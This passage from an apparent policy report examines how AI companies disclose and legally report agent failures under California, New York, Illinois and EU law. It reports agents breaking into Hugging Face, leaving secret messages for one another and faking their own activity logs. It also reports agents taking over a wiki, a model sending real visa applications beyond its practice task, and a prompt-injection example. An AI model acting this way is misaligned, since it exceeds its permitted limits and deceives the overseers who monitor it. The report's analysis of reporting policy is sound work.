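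The companies kept some control over what became public. METR wrote a private report for each of them, and they could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary. Readers cannot tell from a list of approved incidents how bad the others were, though this may be a reasonable condition for access that no outsider would otherwise have had. According to a letter to OpenAI on the website Capitol Releases, Time magazine later quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The letter asked OpenAI for a list of all these incidents.

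### Anthropic's risk reports and the redactions

Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports several times, under different conditions. These reviews show how candid a voluntary report can be and how much a company can still withhold.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release. It also disclosed that filters that should have stopped its models from helping to build biological weapons were off for eleven months in conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of these conversations. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also discusses a section about agents that ran without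 monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources.

A company that wanted only to look good would probably not volunteer any of this. But The Next Web points out that most coverage led with the new risk rating, although the news site considered the missing filters the most serious item in the report. When bad news is deep inside a long technical document, few people may learn of it even though it is public.

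METR's reviews can change what Anthropic publishes. After examining part of the February report, METR (2026) issued a review and then an updated version, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A review of the August report's section on misalignment followed on 20 October. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

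Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but could not share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It therefore planned to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

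The first big test of this approach, on 5 November, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

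On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public version of the August report with a private one. METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

The dispute was partly about wording. In public, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of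 the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's confidence that the speed-up was below 2.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. A detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research could help others do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot check which consideration decided any particular redaction.

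METR obtained the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was left out.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that private review isn't enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If evaluators reach their verdicts on secret evidence, other researchers cannot find their mistakes or develop better methods. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential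 RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for incidents than for research. The date of a break-in, the system affected and what the agent did there would rarely help a competitor build a better model. Companies may have good reasons to withhold customer data or the details of an unfixed vulnerability, but those reasons don't justify withholding everything about the incident.

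### Exchange between competitors

Some information is too sensitive to publish but would be useful to other AI companies. For example, a new method of getting round a model's safeguards may work on several companies' models, but publishing it would also inform attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs a channel for sharing information about failures. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum described how the channel works in a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

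The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as ways of bypassing its safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, and information about them includes who is behind an attack and how it works. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by a model. Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed kinds of safety and security work, such as testing models, improving monitoring and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

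It is hard to judge from outside whether the channel works well. The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and says shared information has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples and does not state the number of reports. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute had described the agreement's implementation and use as unclear, and the brief does little to clarify them.

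The fault in Irregular's testing would have been a good case for it. All four of the AI companies affected are members, and the first to find the problem could have warned the other three. But the fault may not fit any of the three categories, since the weakness was in the test and not in a model. The Forum argues that a narrow scope keeps the information useful and the members willing to take part. That is plausible, but a narrow scope can also exclude ordinary mistakes that several companies are making at once.

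Competition law also makes sharing difficult. Authorities are suspicious when competitors exchange information about unreleased products, because it can help them coordinate prices or plans. If one company warns the others that its next model is dangerously good at cyberattacks, it also tells them how advanced that model is. The Forum says it built legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. But in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June, its executive director asked the US government for clearer guidance on what companies can share under competition and export control law (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Without it, cautious lawyers will probably advise companies to share less than the law allows.

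Members also worry about who might see the information they share. Meserole asked for clarity on when the government might have to publish information that companies had given it voluntarily. The Forum warns in its brief that trust disappears quickly if companies fear that sharing will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore recommends that sharing information not in itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator, and that near misses and other minor events be reported mostly through voluntary channels.

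The Forum's members would benefit from these recommendations, which is a reason for some scepticism. There is a real risk that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators, but a channel that only AI companies can see excludes everyone who might hold them to account. A competitor that receives a warning can fix its own product, but it has no duty to question the sender and little reason to tell the victims.

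### Warning the people affected

People whose systems an agent has entered often need information most urgently, but neither published reports nor the Forum's channel is designed to reach them. Grossman and Milgrom's argument does not solve this problem, because while a customer may become suspicious of a provider that says nothing, a victim that has not noticed a break-in, such as Services Australia, has no reason to.

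A useful notice gives its recipient enough information to act immediately. After a break-in, this includes the exact times and time zone, the systems and accounts involved, how the agent got in, and what it read, copied or changed. The provider should also say whether it still holds any copied data, whether the agent or anyone else could still have access, and what it does not yet know. Hugging Face, for example, could act straight away on OpenAI's request to cancel particular credentials.

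If the provider in the Lisbon example found the cancellation in its logs that afternoon, it would have at least four groups to warn, and they would need different information.

| Recipient | What to tell them first | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel | Which booking the agent cancelled, when, and through which account | Restore the booking, restrict the account, look for other cancellations |
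| The guest | That the room is gone, and who is responsible | Find another room before nightfall, claim the cost |
| The travel agency | What the agent did and which of its permissions made it possible | Switch the agent off, check its other bookings |
| Other businesses using the same agent | The kind of failure, without the guest's details | Check the permissions of their own agents |

If the provider doesn't have the guest's name or telephone number, it has to rely on the hotel to pass on the warning, and should ask the hotel to confirm that it has done so.

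None of these people has to know why the agent cancelled the booking, and a hotel can restore it without knowing what went wrong in the model. Yet companies often give an unfinished investigation as their reason for waiting, as OpenAI did with Australia. The Forum similarly warns that official reports will be unreliable if short deadlines assume the company has already found the root cause. Providers can solve this by sending two notices. The first gives recipients what they need to limit the damage, with the uncertain parts clearly marked, and the second explains the cause once the provider knows it.

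The first notice should go to the organisation's security team and, if the matter is serious, also to a senior person who can be reached by telephone. A copy can reasonably go to an address for tips from the public, but the Medicare email shows the risk of sending the notice only there. The sender should ask for confirmation and try someone else if none arrives within hours.

Recipients also have good reason to distrust such a message, because an unexpected email about a break-in that asks them to change passwords or open a file of evidence looks a lot like fraud. The provider can make the message easier to check by naming a contact who can be reached through the main telephone number on its website. It should keep the technical details of the vulnerability out of any widely read inbox and send them separately, once it knows it has reached the right people.

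## What the law requires providers to report

Only a legal duty can make a provider report a failure when it chooses not to warn anyone. California and the European Union already impose such duties on companies with the most powerful AI models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws cover fewer failures than one might expect. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no known breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the state laws' threshold for reporting. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covered even the attack on Hugging Face.

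### The duties compared

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law. It applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
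- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control, and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

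New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, which people use in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit. Both articles rely on the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a guide to the rules. The term covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or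 the environment.

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show how they will comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI has signed the full code.

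The table gives the position in early December 2026. A dash means that none of the legal texts and commentaries cited gives the detail.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
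| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | At most 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same four items | – | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Commission template (2025 draft) |
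| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | – | – | Confidential under Article 78 | Confidential under Article 78 |
| Maximum fine for silence | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | – | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
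| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Planned for August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying the related rules |

The state deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to a memo by Governor Kathy Hochul quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours in Illinois start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred.

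This could matter a lot in a case like the Medicare breach, where OpenAI delayed telling Australia because it wanted to finish investigating. Under the wording in Hochul's memo, a company could delay its determination for the same reason. In Illinois, the reporting period would already have started. Suppose the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, all three laws had been in force, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest possible date. Its report would have been due by 15 August in Illinois and by 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September. None of the three reporting periods would have started before OpenAI noticed the breach.

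Even a report filed on time might not have helped Australia. SB 53 requires a developer to inform California, but not the organisation that its agent has broken into. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Otherwise, OpenAI could have met its duty by filing a report with a California state office, without telling Services Australia.

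The report can also be very short. California requires only the four items in the table, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four for New York. Developers don't have to state when they detected the failure, whom they warned or what they fixed. In California they file through an Office of Emergency Services portal that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

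A large company could treat California's fine for failing to report as a minor expense, but the EU's penalties are much heavier. California's duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, and only the state's Attorney General can sue them. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these companies. New York's maximum is higher, at $3 million for repeat violations, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the EU's maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million.

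New York's law is further along than Illinois's. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says that all frontier developers must report incidents to the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the law's substantive duties begin only in 2028.

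Article 73 could eventually matter a great deal for agents that businesses use for tasks such as screening job applicants. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* gives August 2026 as the article's start date. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, and the article has little to apply to without them. The travel agent in the Lisbon example would probably not count as high-risk anyway, and the guest's lost room would not meet the state definition either.

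Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's duty mostly concerns illegal content. Under Article 14 of its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers such content must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. A break-in by an agent is more likely to fall under China's general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025 these have required the victim, as operator of the affected network, to report larger incidents within hours.

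### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Arnold and Llerena applied the shared definition to the attack and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the attack caused no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Even if a criminal stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, SB 53 would not require a report under the category on weights until someone was hurt. The act's rules protecting employees use a wider definition, under which damage to property is enough.

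This leaves the category on deception, which has three elements. Arnold and Llerena consider each of them uncertain.

For the incident to be reportable, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. One could argue that they did, because they bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, or that they simply used every available means to solve the task. In July, when Arnold and Llerena were writing, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. There is now stronger evidence of deception. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking records that a developer uses for monitoring looks like a clear case of deception,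 whatever one thinks about an agent's intentions.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so SB 53 exempts only deception in tests meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation of their skill at cyberattacks in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met, since OpenAI did not design the test to produce an attack on a real company. Mission Local describes SB 53 more loosely, as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which would exempt deception during any test.

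The hardest element to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of what agents do, and that this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. One could reasonably argue that the attack still meets this requirement, because it involved both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control, which the law lists among the routes to catastrophe. But the law doesn't give a baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer could argue that its earlier tests had already revealed the danger and the real attack demonstrated nothing new.

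A report is mandatory only if all three elements are met. Suppose a company's lawyers think each element is 70% likely to be met, independently of the others. The chance that all three are met is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The lawyers could therefore advise the company that it probably has no duty to report, even though they think each element is probably met.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell below the threshold. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the falsified logs, and the state would have a better basis for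 its view if it addressed those findings.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can do little to check, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an anonymised, aggregated summary every year. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing reportable happened or companies decided not to report.

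### The same breach under EU law

Applying the AI Act to the attack raises disputes about how serious the harm was and whether the Act covers models in testing.

The attack did not kill anyone, and there is no sign that it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The remaining possible grounds for reporting it are harm to fundamental rights and harm to property. Under draft Commission guidance on Article 73, summarised by Taylor Wessing (2025), an infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. The seriousness of property damage depends on its economic impact, its permanence and the property's cultural significance. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and cancel stolen credentials, which costs money but is difficult to describe as lasting damage. Fischer and Presta therefore write that the definition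 arguably would not cover the attack.

The Commission takes a wider view. Its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models state that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. The Code of Practice supports the Commission's view because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which would make little sense if providers didn't have to report them. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, five days after it connected its agents with the attack. However, the Code is voluntary too, and a court could still decide that an incident is serious under Article 3(49) only if it leads to one of the harms listed there. Bastians and Herbosch concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (October 2026) that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

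The other dispute concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI models that are not yet on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. This is a good argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has attributed most of the attack to the other model, an unreleased research prototype.

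The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment and affects real systems. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, but Hugging Face's servers were real. A strict reading of the exemption would free companies from reporting on their most capable models, which are often tested with fewer safeguards than usual, even after those models had attacked somebody. That seems a bad result for a safety law, but the strict reading may still be correct.

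OpenAI notified the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face incident. But by 18 September it had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

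News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki, but Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report it. Both appear to rely on the same remarks from early September, in which the Commission warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so even if The Next Web is right, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

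### The AI Office's investigation

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation covers the Hugging Face attack and the intrusions by Anthropic's models into three organisations.

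According to the Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed on the same day that the office had sent such requests, but did not name the recipients. The requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One issue is whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

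These requests are a clear improvement on the earlier voluntary disclosures, because the AI Office chooses the questions and a company risks a fine if it supplies incomplete information. They don't settle whether the companies were required to report the incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta reported that the investigation had been opened, but mentioned no finding or fine.

If the AI Office fines a company for failing to report, a court may have to decide both disputes about the definition. If the Office instead relies on the general duty to assess and reduce risks, the reporting rules could remain unclear, leaving companies with only the Commission's non-binding guidance when they decide whether to report the next break-in.

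### Duties under older laws

Laws on data breaches and securities also apply to AI agents. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that UK and EU data protection duties are the same whether or not there was a human attacker. If an agent obtains personal data from a company's server, that company may have to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

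All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is important to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers by concealing known dangers, but this power does not create a general duty to report.

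These laws would have produced little information about the failures of 2026. Fischer and Presta note that most of the known attacks did not expose personal data. When data is exposed, the duty to notify generally falls on the organisation that held it, which may not have noticed the intrusion. Securities rules protect investors, so a giant AI company may not have to disclose a break-in that is disastrous for a small victim but too minor to matter to the company's investors. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach or injury, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

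### Narrow and wide triggers

There are good reasons not to require a report every time an agent misbehaves. Reports take up the time of engineers and lawyers, often while they are still trying to contain the damage. Companies also need to know in advance which events count. An office that receives too many trivial reports may overlook an important one. Taylor Wessing explains the EU's high threshold for fundamental rights as a way to prevent a flood of reports. AI agents could produce such a flood because they run so often. OpenAI's search of its old logs covered "billions" of runs. If only one run in a million included an unexpected action, and the law required a report for each, OpenAI alone would have to file thousands.

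The argument that reporting takes too much work is weaker for the existing state laws, because they require only a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law with such light requirements can reasonably cover many more events, and that narrow triggers make more sense when each report takes a lot of work. California combines a very high reporting threshold with a very short form, so its law saves companies little work while missing most of the information that broader reporting would provide.

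Narrow definitions can also be unclear. The state category on deception is narrow, yet lawyers can argue about every part of it. DLA Piper reports broad criticism from industry that many of the terms in the EU's definition are vague or undefined. A reporting duty triggered by a specific event, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission, would cover more of the failures of 2026. It would also be easier to apply, because the company would not first have to decide whether the agent had "deceived" anyone or how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

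Arnold and Llerena also object that companies often cannot know whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until they have investigated it. A report is meant to start that investigation, so the law should not require the answers beforehand. If a model killed 50 people, the government would probably hear about it without a reporting law. For less urgent cases, they suggest a simple notice, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the damage. This would address much of the concern that reporting distracts engineers in an emergency.

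New York originally planned to require reports of a wider range of events. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that covered events providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a model escaping or acting without a user's request. A spokesperson for the bill's sponsor confirmed that it could cover events that had not yet caused harm. That wording would have fitted the Hugging Face attack much better, though companies could still have disputed how much the risk had increased. The final version adopted California's definition.

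Even a wider definition could miss failures that build up across many agents. Tech Policy Press's *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one agent causes one incident. If hundreds of agents each do something minor, no single action may be serious enough to report.

The threshold in California will not be easy to correct, although Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could change which companies have to report without changing what they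 report. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

### Bills in Congress

No US federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Several bills, including the AI Incident Reporting Act, would change the federal rules. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A separate Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. An older bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have AI companies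 evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A federal reporting duty could also replace California's in practice. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Developers that follow that standard do not have to report to the state as well.

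## Reporting near misses and losses of control

Most reporting triggers in existing law require a death, an injury or a large financial loss. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published guidance that starts much earlier, when an agent goes beyond its instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's current term for AI. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The last three cover informing affected parties, the government and the public.

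### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit. The actions can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and they don't have to affect anyone outside the company.

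A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. "Near miss" usually means that harm almost happened. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing has caused a control incident, although Wei and Heim would call the event a near miss. The two sets of definitions also classify the Lisbon booking differently, assuming that cancelling a stranger's room is "significant".

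| What happens | Wei and Heim | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A tester finds that the agent treats other people's bookings as obstacles | Hazard | Neither category, since nothing has happened yet |
| The agent tries to cancel a booking, but the hotel's system refuses | Near miss | Control near-miss |
| The agent cancels the booking, and a clerk restores it in time | Near miss | Control incident |
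| The agent cancels the booking, and the guest loses the room | Harm event | Control incident |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make the agent cancel the booking, and the guest loses the room | Harm event | Not primarily a control incident |

The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, whereas in a control incident, the source of the problem is an AI system. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine it should have left alone.

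### The visa applications and a hijacked agent

The definition fits the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the State Department. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form and nobody had told it to use the real one, so the submissions were uninstructed. The practice environment at least implicitly set the limits of the task, and the model went beyond them. The agencies also list unauthorised contact with outsiders among their examples. The definition applies even though the State Department processed none of the applications. Hoefer also thinks the case looks like a control incident.

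A company could still argue about what "significant" means. One incomplete form in May might have seemed trivial, but 19 more in August are hard to dismiss. "Occurrence" could mean one incident or 20 here, so two companies could count the same behaviour very differently. If Anthropic's network had blocked the model from reaching the real website, the attempt would have been a near miss.

Google's case is harder because Gemini was told to hack a company, though a fictional one. But the exercise implicitly limited Gemini to a target that did not exist, and the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. Google's lawyers and the agencies would probably disagree about this case.

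An attacker can also hijack an agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, the travel agency's agent might read a hotel review containing invisible instructions to send the traveller's passport details to a stranger, and obey them. The agencies regard this action as instructed, because an "adversarial source" directed it, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view when somebody has planted a hidden trigger in a model.

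These cases are worth keeping apart because they need different fixes. The provider of the hijacked agent has to make it ignore commands from untrusted text. That fix does not apply to Anthropic's model, which received no such commands.

But a provider may not know which kind of case it has until it investigates. At first it may see only that passport details have gone to an unknown address, and it would probably rather blame an attacker than its own agent. Some cases are mixed. The hidden text might ask the agent only to make a particular booking, and the agent might then switch off an approval step to complete it, without being told to. An initial report should therefore describe what the agent did and leave the cause for later.

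The channel in the three agencies' guidance is voluntary and covers control incidents and near-misses. Reports of hijackings may reach the government by another route. Hoefer writes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, is looking at a broader range of incidents, including hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). In October the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

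### The evidence for collecting near misses

Serious accidents are rare, so an organisation that studies only accidents learns slowly and after others have already been harmed. Near misses offer more cases to study. As Hoefer points out, they can reveal which controls repeatedly come close to failing and which safeguards catch the failures.

OpenAI had such a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. This affected nobody outside OpenAI, so it was a near miss in the usual sense, and it would probably have counted as a control incident under the guidance published three months later. If OpenAI had reported it within 72 hours, the recipient would have known by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The report might have changed nothing, since OpenAI had the same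 information and still resumed its tests, but a recipient with no tests to finish could have asked why it was safe to continue.

Wei and Heim cite two figures from other fields. A study of hospital incident reports found that under 1% of the incidents involved major harm, 18% minor harm and 82% no harm. The other figure is an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm.

These figures measure different things. The hospital study counts errors that staff reported, and they may well have left out many harmless ones. Its "no harm" group can include both errors that somebody caught in time and errors that reached a patient but happened to do no harm. The figure of 300 is the top of an estimated range for how often near misses happen, whether or not anyone reports them.

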